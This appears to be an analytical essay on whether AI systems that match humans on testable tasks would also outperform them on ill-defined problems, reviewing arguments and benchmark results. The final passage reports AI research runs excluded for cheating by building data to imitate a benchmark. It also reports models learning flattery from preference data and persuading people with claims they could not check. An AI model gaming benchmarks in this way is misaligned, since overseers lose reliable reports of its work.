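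A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* offers some historical evidence about what happens when the number of minds increases. He points out that the world may now have 1,000 or even 10,000 times as many composers as in the 18th and 19th centuries, with better training, but not 1,000 Mozarts. He also counted scientific and technical advances on four lists and found that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thinks that science is limited by how well people recognise and spread good work, and that adding more scientists achieves almost nothing.

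Other readers think the easy discoveries have already been made. One, who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, says the first experiments won a Nobel Prize and were simple enough for many people to do, while publishable experiments a few years later were extremely difficult. Another points out that general relativity can't be invented repeatedly. The readers acknowledge that the same numbers fit both explanations. If recognition is the limit, millions of AI researchers would mostly produce more unread papers. If the problems are getting harder, the extra researchers would help, though each additional one would help less.

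Bostrom's more ambitious reply is that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a system that was only fast could use its time to build one with better judgement. Good's argument about machines that design better machines is similar. But the fast system would need a way to tell which of its designs had better judgement. It could test them on forecasts, which eventually turn out right or wrong. For judgement about how to live, it would again have to choose among attempts without a reliable way to judge them.

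Good himself, however, says in a passage on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people are more imaginative. A system that tries enough combinations will find some surprising ones, so making many attempts might compensate for a lack of imagination, but it doesn't make up for poor judgement in the same way.

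Of the four arguments, this one depends least on general intelligence. A system that could only propose and judge research questions, but did both as well as a person, would gain as much from running faster and in many copies as one that could also write poetry and diagnose illnesses.

### A common cause

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long drawn attention to the fact that people reached the moon with brains that evolution had not selected for space travel. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, and neither can learn the other's trade. People have no instinct for building either, but they can learn to build both. Applied to AI, the argument goes as follows:

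1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could find food, avoid predators and deal with other people, and never rewarded anyone for designing rockets or proving theorems.
2. People can nevertheless do these things, and chimpanzees cannot.
3. The best explanation is that people have a flexible capacity, or a small set of them, that works on many kinds of problem, including new ones.
4. An AI system that matches people on every testable task probably has such a capacity too.
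5. Its ability will therefore extend to ill-defined problems.

This flexible capacity is distinct from g, which describes differences among people rather than between people and chimpanzees. Someone who thinks g is only a statistical summary can therefore still accept the first three premises.

The human capacity that made the moon landing possible seems to cover ill-defined problems as well as well-defined ones. The same brains also produced legal systems, novels and new sciences, none of which came with set criteria for success. A sceptic could reply that the moon landing can't show this because it was a well-defined problem, but it became well-defined only after people had worked out what the moon was.

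It is less clear that the capacity belongs to individual brains. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* discusses why chimpanzees have nothing close to human culture, and points out that no other animal has even a simple language, not even parrots, which can physically form words. Two of the explanations it considers are that cultural skills are of little use to a species without enough general and social ability, and that evolution did not select directly for those skills in such species. If much of the human lead comes from culture, the moon landing shows what people can do with thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and someone who grew up without that knowledge could not have designed even a simple rocket.

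This does not necessarily count against the claim, because language models learn from an enormous written record and so inherit much of what culture has accumulated. But if success depends heavily on that knowledge, a model could do well on familiar problems because it has absorbed what people wrote about them, without having the flexibility that produced the knowledge.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The moon landing is good evidence of flexibility because nothing in evolution had prepared people for it. An AI system's high scores are weaker evidence because, as Chollet argued, developers can produce skill at a task with enough training data. For example, programs that play Go better than any human can't do anything else.

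However, training a system separately for every task would be very expensive, and people can always invent another task, so a flexible system may be the only affordable way to match people on every task. Brockman told Kantrowitz that speech, images and text can now all come from one core technology, despite looking very different. Marcus is less impressed by such unification. R&D World reports that his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of biological molecules. Neither example settles the matter, since one technology can support many separately trained skills, and the success of a specialised system doesn't show that a general one is impossible. Success on kinds of problem that the developers had not anticipated would be better evidence for the fourth premise than high scores on familiar tests.

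The common-cause argument is the only one of the four that requires general intelligence in the causal sense, as something inside a system that produces its ability across many tasks. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is that he never discusses the nature of intelligence in any depth. The common-cause argument requires such a discussion, because whether the capacity extends to ill-defined problems depends on what it is. The surplus argument hardly needs one, since intelligence can be treated there as a list of abilities.

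Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that the system could tackle ill-defined problems, not that it would outperform people on them. People may keep an advantage on tasks that evolution prepared them for, such as dealing with relatives and rivals. An AI system with an equally flexible mind but without that preparation might understand a family quarrel and still give worse advice than a sensible person would.

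## Arguments that ill-defined problems need something else

Many sceptics think that ill-defined problems require something AI systems lack, however well those systems do on tests. They disagree about whether the missing thing is a separate kind of intelligence, a way to reward good answers during training, the ability to doubt what everyone believes, the ability to frame a problem, or a life of one's own. Some object only to today's language models, and a new training method could make those objections obsolete, but it would not affect objections to machines in general.

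### Intelligence that cannot be traded

Mastroianni's first essay on the subject, in Experimental History, argues roughly as follows:

1. Well-defined and ill-defined problems require completely different skills.
2. All of AI's progress has been on well-defined problems.
3. This will continue, because people have to give an AI system data to learn from, and choosing the data requires defining the problem.
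4. AI will therefore eventually outperform people on every well-defined problem, but it is "hopeless" on the rest.

The two kinds of ability partly overlap in people, which counts against the first premise. The third premise fits a system trained to find tumours using scans labelled by doctors. It fits language models less well, because their developers collect text about almost everything without deciding which problems it should help solve. When someone asks a model what to do about an ageing parent, the answer draws on text that nobody chose for that purpose.

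In *Infinite midwit*, a later essay in Experimental History, Mastroianni calls the two skills "objective" and "subjective" intelligence and denies that one can be exchanged for the other. He says people who expect superintelligence assume that intelligence works like the board game Settlers of Catan, where players with too much of one resource can trade it for another. On that assumption, enough skill at testable problems can be exchanged for every other skill. As counterexamples, he describes a very clever college friend who arrived late to exams, forgot to hand in finished essays and never managed to use his intelligence to become more organised, and Scott Adams, whose comic strip *Dilbert* was hugely successful but whose burritos and restaurant failed.

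These cases show that having a lot of one ability doesn't automatically produce another. But the claim doesn't depend on that happening, because developers could train a system for both, just as a good chemistry student can also take French lessons. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can train the second kind of ability, and Mastroianni says no one can.

Mastroianni also doubts that adding objective intelligence would help much with problems that need both kinds. When his doctoral adviser was a student, psychologists recruited participants by telephone, and 30 in a semester was a good result. Software later doubled the speed, and an online marketplace made recruitment about a thousand times faster. But Mastroianni questions whether psychology has made much progress, because he thinks it lacks new paradigms rather than data. In this respect, psychology resembles a task whose result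 is only as good as its weakest part. This is one researcher's view of one field, but it is a fair warning against expecting faster data collection to lead to better questions. It is weaker evidence about a system that could also propose the questions, which recruitment software cannot do.

### Does predicting words limit what a model can do?

Language models look like a counterexample to Mastroianni's view because they write film scripts, and writing a good script is an ill-defined problem. He replies in his first essay that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, doesn't really write scripts. It predicts which word comes next, and that problem has clear rules and a definite answer. His reply has three steps:

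1. Predicting the next word is a well-defined problem.
2. A system that learned by solving a well-defined problem only ever solves that problem, whatever its output looks like.
3. A language model that writes a script is therefore still solving a well-defined problem.

The first premise is true during training. Suppose a novel contains the words "She opened the letter". After "She opened the", the model assigns a probability to every next word, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of "letter". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct word. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the error falls from 2.3 to 0.7.

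But when someone asks the trained model for a new script, there is no existing text to compare it with, so no next word is the correct one. The test that made the training problem well-defined no longer applies, even though the script can still be good or bad.

The second premise rests on a confusion between how a system got its abilities and what it can use them for. Natural selection favored only traits that aided reproduction, yet it produced people who write novels. Nor is writing a novel a physics problem just because a novelist's neurons obey the laws of physics.

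There is a little direct evidence that models can do things their training text does not contain. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a language model trained only on text published before 1931. They showed models of this kind a few example programs in Python, which dates from 1991, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some of them. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

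All the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples, and models trained on modern text did much better. The experiment still shows that learning to predict old text can produce some skill at a task the writers of that text had never heard of. But programming is well-defined, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's abilities extend to ill-defined problems.

### What training can reward

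Developers also train models to give better answers than simple imitation would produce, and this leads to a stronger objection. Mastroianni puts it briefly in *Infinite midwit*: "you can't minimize what you can't measure." In full, the argument is:

1. To make a system better than the people whose text it learned from, developers have to reward good answers.
2. They can do this only if they can tell good answers from bad ones.
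3. For ill-defined problems, there is no agreed way to tell.
4. Training therefore cannot make a system better than people at ill-defined problems.

Training on a verifiable reward shows why the test matters. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to solve an equation, and an automatic checker finds that two are right. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer earns 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method makes the steps in the right attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to use methods that work, including some that no person taught it. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. No automatic checker can mark eight answers to the question of whether to have children.

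Skill gained this way might still spread to problems without a checker. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained with automatic checks on problems such as mathematics and programming. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16% to over 70%. But DeepSeek reported that the model was still limited at writing and answering open-ended questions. For its main model, R1, the company added examples of good answers and a reward based on human preferences. R1-Zero had skipped the usual stage in which a model learns to answer users helpfully, and this may explain its weak writing better than a failure of its mathematical skill to spread.

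More recent evidence comes from *EurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark of 26 long scientific tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics. An AI system has to run experiments, find a mechanism that explains the observations, and derive scientific insights from it. Current systems surpassed human scientists at predicting the data but fell well short at deriving insights. This fits the argument, because prediction errors are easy to score, but it doesn't show that training caused the gap. The benchmark also lists 306 insights that a good mechanism should support, so even deriving insights had something like an answer key.

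The third premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because training requires only a judge that is right often enough to be useful, not an agreed test. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict their choices, and use its predictions as the reward. They can also write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and have an AI system mark each item. A rubric for advice about moving a parent into a care home might give points for asking what the parent wants and for mentioning that a nurse could visit.

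Even a judge swayed by irrelevant charm can pick out much better answers. Suppose the quality and charm of answers are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge's score is 0.8 times the quality plus 0.6 times the charm, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score, 2.0 in quality and 1.5 in charm.

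The danger is that a judge might reward something harmful. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred flattering answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship. A model that learned from such preferences could earn rising scores while its advice got worse. Rubrics avoid some of this, but they cover only the parts of the problem their writers thought of, which are probably the better-defined ones.

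Research taste presents the same difficulty. A developer could train a judge on pairs of old papers to predict which one other researchers cited more. There would be plenty of data, but papers also get cited because their topics are fashionable. Experts' first impressions of an idea are not much better as a reward. Si and colleagues found that scores for research ideas mostly correlated only weakly with scores for the finished projects.

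Mastroianni's account of how he acquired his taste suggests that a training signal doesn't have to be a number. He says in *Infinite midwit* that the most important thing he learned during his doctorate was to be bored by the right ideas, which he learned by proposing ideas to his adviser for five years and seeing which ones bored the adviser. He insists that nobody could put a number on this or check it with a panel of experts. But the adviser's reactions did teach him, and a developer could in principle train a model on similar reactions. One person's reactions over five years are far less data than models usually need, and the model might only learn to copy that person's taste. Still, if people can learn judgement from other people's reactions, the lack of an agreed test doesn't rule out teaching it to a model.

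Mastroianni concedes that AI might one day write better essays than his if someone found a way of "hardening the squishy problems". His later argument is therefore about current methods, whereas his first essay seemed to dismiss AI altogether.

### Beliefs ahead of the evidence

Mastroianni's first essay also imagines a very capable AI in ancient Greece that has learned everything people know. If someone asks it how to land on the moon, it answers that the moon is a god and nobody can land there. The argument behind the example is:

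1. An AI system gets its beliefs from what people have already said and written.
2. On some questions, nearly everyone is wrong.
3. Solving some ill-defined problems requires rejecting what nearly everyone believes.
4. AI systems will therefore fail at those problems.

The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a similar argument in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything published by then. That text would contain many more claims that the sun goes round the earth than the reverse, so they expect the model's answers to contradict Galileo. They also discuss the Wright brothers, who believed in powered flight when much of the evidence seemed to be against it. The brothers used their theory to decide which experiments to run, which produced the missing evidence.

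But the written record is rarely unanimous. The Greek philosopher Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the moon was made of earth and had plains and ravines, and a library in 1633 could have included works by Copernicus and Kepler. An AI that compared arguments might have answered these questions correctly, though one that only counted opinions would not. The examples also demand more of the AI than matching most humans. Most ancient Greeks would not have worked out that the moon was a rock, so an AI that called it a god would have done as well as they did and worse only than people like Anaxagoras. And an AI that could run its own experiments would not have to rely on what people had written.

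*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) formalizes the objection as a limit on language models. It defines a boundary on a model's knowledge, set by its training data, including the date of the latest item, and aims to identify when failure beyond that boundary is inevitable. But limited knowledge doesn't necessarily prevent someone from working out new things from what they know. Einstein wrote his 1905 papers without any information from after that year.

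*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats discoveries as facts missing from the training data. It uses the number of "monofacts", which appear in the data exactly once, to estimate how much is missing. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 10% of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, there is about a 10% chance that the next observation will be of something new. The paper places discoveries on a small frontier of conjectures, with far more falsehoods beyond it. The frontier also contains hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. If this is right, a model can go beyond its data, but it also needs a way to tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

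Demis Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether AI can do this. He presented it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the system would then have to produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, independently. A Chinese article by 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a different version, in which the system has no knowledge from after 1901 and must derive Einstein's 1905 results without hints.

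The choice of date matters because by 1911 Einstein had already framed much of the problem. He had published special relativity and the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A system with the 1901 cutoff would know the equations of electromagnetism and the failed attempts to detect the earth's motion through space, but it would still have to work out which assumption to give up, namely that time is the same for everyone.

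Passing either test would be strong evidence that AI can reject accepted ideas. Failing would be weaker evidence that it can't, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity. Relativity is also unusual because astronomers could later check it against the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight, so a system that passed might still have no good way to judge which career would suit someone.

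*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget what it knows does not reliably remove later knowledge, so researchers have to run the test by training a new model on old text, as Levine and colleagues did with Talkie. Levine's team suggests checking whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as a helicopter patented in 1935, but reports no discoveries so far. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answers describe a second world war as doubtful and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. These answers seem to echo their time, as Mastroianni predicts, though few people in 1930 would have described 2026 much better.

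Another model, GPT-1900, comes closer to Hassabis's test. It learned from text written before 1900 and then from physics texts. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer's description of one version, explains that further training rewarded the model for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better. But someone who already knew which observations mattered selected them for the model, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which oddities in the physics of his day mattered.

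These models are also too weak for their failures to mean much. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on multiple-choice questions from school science exams, where guessing gets about 25%. The basic version of GPT-1900 got 23.9%, their own model got 27.9% and Talkie got 35.6%, while a small modern model got 51.6%. Some of the gap is due to questions that would have made no sense at the time. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between Talkie and a modern twin roughly halved.

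In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Even if such a model succeeded, the result would be hard to trust, because later knowledge leaks into their training text. Talkie's text was supposed to end in 1930, but the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

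### Who frames the problem

Mastroianni accepts that people turned many ill-defined problems into well-defined ones. If AI will eventually win at every well-defined problem, what remains for people is the work of defining them. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people already do this work for AI systems, and he calls the systems' dependence on it "anthropogenic debt":

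1. A general intelligence would have to handle a problem from start to finish, including how to represent it and what counts as a solution.
2. With current systems, people do all of this, and the machine only adjusts its internal numbers to fit.
3. Current systems are therefore not generally intelligent, however well they score.

One of Roitblat's examples is the Bongard problem, a visual puzzle that shows two groups of six simple drawings. The solver has to say what all the drawings in the first group share that none in the second group has. The answer could be almost any visual feature. The programmer Kharagorgiev got a system to do passably well at a simpler version. He trained it on a million images made from 24 basic elements and reduced the question to which of two pictures belonged with the first group. Roitblat gives the programmer most of the credit for the result.

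He also discusses a study that compared a language model's diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could use the model. The researchers had spent a lot of time refining the model's instructions, while the doctors wrote theirs in minutes. Roitblat concludes that the study measured the quality of the instructions rather than of the model.

His second premise combines two kinds of human contribution. He lists the number of layers in the network and the training data, but also the choice of problem and the instructions for each task. The layers and data helped make the system what it is, much as evolution and schooling help make a physicist, and we don't give physicists less credit for their discoveries because they were taught. The choice of problem and the instructions matter more for the claim, because whoever supplies them has done part of the work. A fair comparison would give a person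 and an AI system the same vague request, such as making a town's traffic less miserable, and see how each frames it.

Roitblat also thinks that current models cannot solve "insight" problems unless someone has already published the solution. For example, suppose someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a person far too long. But no arrangement can work, because every domino covers one black and one white square, and removing two opposite corners, which have the same colour, leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

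Claude's part in the Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with Roitblat's view, because there was no published solution for Claude to copy. But Alpöge chose the problem and guided some of the work, so the proof is weaker evidence that AI can frame problems for itself.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, make a narrower argument about framing in physics. They divide discoveries into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They give examples of AI making the first two kinds of discovery, including protein structures and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but put only a question mark for the third. They think the critical skill AI lacks is posing the right questions or inventing the right principles.

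Shalyt and colleagues think the most prominent AI systems are moving away from this skill. Early programs looked for equations, while many recent ones predict accurately without giving an explicit theory. They argue that such a predictor can't have the kind of crisis that precedes a scientific revolution, because when it fails, people can only adjust it. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. A system that only learned to predict Mercury's position could learn the drift as one more pattern, and nobody would have a reason to ask what caused it.

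But they attribute the trend to incentives and practical choices, and they want researchers to build systems that can find good questions. Roitblat also accepts that general intelligence may be possible after further inventions. These arguments are about current AI, and developers could in principle answer them.

### Arguments against any AI

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that no system that runs on algorithms can have general intelligence. An engine block belongs in a car, but it can also serve as the frame of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Their argument runs as follows:

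1. Dealing with an open-ended world often requires finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance or deduce the new ones from the old.
3. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that its program already defines.
4. No algorithm can therefore find genuinely new uses.

They add that living things notice uses because they have goals of their own, starting with staying alive.

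The second premise is plausible, but the third is doubtful. A program can produce possibilities without being given a list of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it can form about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words, and some of these describe uses that nobody has thought of. Most of the strings are nonsense, so the difficult part is recognising a useful one and finding out whether it works. Judging answers in this way is a serious problem, but people face it too. The program also doesn't need to want coconut milk, because a thirsty person can give it the goal.

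Another argument is that good judgement about life depends on having a life of one's own. *Infinite midwit* points out that machines "don't have lives they can ruin", and compares a language model to someone who can read a cookbook but can't taste the meal. Someone who has been through a divorce may well understand a friend's divorce better. But people give good advice about things that have never happened to them, and having something at stake can distort judgement. A parent who pushes a child towards medicine, for example, may be thinking of their own disappointments.

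Mastroianni also notes that human experts risk their reputations. If a statistician makes a mistake in a joint paper, the statistician shares the blame, but nobody can fire or disbar a computer. This is a good reason to want a person responsible for important decisions, but it doesn't show that the person's answer is better.

A final argument applies to every adviser, human or machine. Mastroianni quotes the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne, who thought that people can become learned through other people's learning but wise only through their own wisdom. Applied to the question of how to live, the argument is:

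1. Whether a life is good depends partly on whether the person living it accepts it as their own.
2. Nobody else can do this for them.
3. Nobody else can therefore settle how they should live.

Even if all of this is true, AI might still give better advice than people do. A patient has the right to decide whether to have an operation, but the surgeon usually knows more about the risks. Similarly, an AI system might give better career advice than any friend, although the decision would still belong to the person asking.

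If AI is hopeless at ill-defined problems, then on the inclusive reading it would not match humans on every intellectual task. Hassabis wants a standard this broad. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, "And I mean all." The argument would therefore show that AGI in this sense is impossible, not that it would fail to outperform people.

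On the inclusive reading, a sceptic who rejects the inference itself has to explain why AI could match people on ill-defined problems but not outperform them. Of the arguments here, the one about training comes closest to explaining this. Imitating what people write might bring a system to human level, but developers might not be able to improve it further without a reliable way to reward better answers.

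## How AI systems have done on ill-defined work

Researchers have tested AI systems on problems that lack a stated goal, an agreed standard of success, or both. None of these systems matches humans on every intellectual task, so the tests can't directly show whether a system that did would outperform humans on ill-defined problems. But the results suggest which kinds of missing information cause AI systems trouble, and whether systems that do better on tasks with checkable answers also do better on tasks without them.

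### A checkable benchmark for contrast

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, each with an answer that a computer can check. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch has since reported scores of 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%.

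The first and last figures come from partly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, and to their solutions. But there was no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch had kept back. Astra's score means it failed only about one of the 43 corrected problems.

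Other checkable work has proved much harder for AI systems. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes. The best system on its leaderboard completes 45.9% of them, and Astra completes 42.6%. So when an AI system fails at a long, open-ended project, the lack of a clear test for success may not be the only reason.

### A hidden goal

In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each game. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with another.

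The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. ARC Prize explains that its standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

With the adapter's memory, Astra scored 96.7% even on its lowest reasoning setting, far above its best result with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. So some of the models' apparent inability to discover goals was due to forgetting.

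Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web acknowledged that it had made the same comparison, and noted that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Leaving out those who failed makes the baseline harder to beat. With the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline, on average. The adapter is probably the fairer setting for comparing Astra with people, since people can remember their earlier moves.

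Astra can therefore discover an unstated goal with less trial and error than most people. But every game had a goal to find, while someone who is unsure what to do with their retirement may not have a hidden goal.

### Messy questions with a definite outcome

Forecasting an election or a war takes judgement about what matters, but forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares language models with people using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

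In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments (lower is better). The best models had already passed the general public, and the institute projected by extrapolation that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. In a summer 2025 Metaculus tournament, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants. These results are a year old and come from much weaker models than today's, so they probably understate what AI can now do.

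Persuasion is similar, because no rule determines which argument will work on a stranger, but researchers can measure whether the stranger's opinion changes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

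| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points gained over control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
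| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and could win up to £1,000, yet no individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

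AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote almost 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI didn't have to pick out its good arguments, because it could send more of them and the other person could respond to whichever ones worked.

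Five to ten months later, the effects had mostly faded. AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

In this case, AI outperformed skilled people at an ill-defined task, but the task was to change people's minds, whether or not their views improved. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Tests that rely on human judges could also mislead, because judges may prefer an AI's answer for the same reasons that people found its arguments convincing.

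### Experts as the test

Most professional work is good enough if someone who knows the job would accept it. GDPval applies this standard in blind comparisons of AI and professional work. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model's work matched or beat the professional's in just under half of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did so in 83%.

AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which also relies on human judgement. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) describes 240 projects from 23 areas of digital freelance work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and that a project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. At launch, the best system automated 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant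 Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the gains may not be entirely due to the models themselves.

Both benchmarks use human judges, so that can't explain the difference between 83% and 15.8%. The freelance projects are much longer, averaging about 29 hours of human work compared with about seven for a GDPval task. Many also involve animation, architecture or other visual work, where an AI system may understand the brief and still produce a broken file.

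In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks and found their tasks well-defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer's client has usually already decided what to ask for. Success on these projects would therefore show that AI can meet a professional standard, but not that it can decide which project is worth doing.

Software allows a more direct comparison between passing a test and satisfying an expert. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to use as it stood. Some lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. In a larger METR study in 2026, maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests, after adjusting for how often maintainers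 reject human-written changes. Human programmers can normally revise their code after a rejection, but the AI systems could not, so they are probably more useful in practice than this result suggests.

In creative writing, how AI compares with humans can depend on who is judging. Porter and Machery reported in 2024 that ordinary readers rated poems by GPT-3.5 above poems by famous poets and could not reliably tell which were which. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and writers from leading American graduate programmes imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked only from instructions, but they preferred the AI passages after the researchers trained a model further on individual authors' books.

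This reversal is evidence against the idea that AI cannot reach a standard that nobody can write down. But the researchers had chosen which author to imitate, and writing a short passage in someone else's style is far less open-ended than writing a novel. A novelist also has to decide what the book is about and whose voice to use.

### Research with and without a target

Two studies from summer 2026 tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on different kinds of AI research. In one, researchers had chosen the measure of success. In the other, the model was given a research question and had to decide what would count as a good answer.

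In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten ways in which AI models misbehave, such as deceiving people or giving in to a user's false belief. For each one, five copies of Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on training methods to reduce the behaviour in a smaller model. Every method was scored on three to five benchmarks. The copies could see each other's scores and build on the best-scoring methods.

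The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on a benchmark that the AI researchers never saw. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten kinds, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to pass it.

The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI's figure was the best of about 150 scored methods, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Comparing the AI runs with each other is more informative. Runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs in which the AI chose its own approach, so human direction added nothing measurable once the benchmarks were in place. But people had chosen the benchmarks, and the researchers also had to exclude 2.4% of the AI's 1,601 runs for cheating,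 such as building training data to imitate a benchmark.

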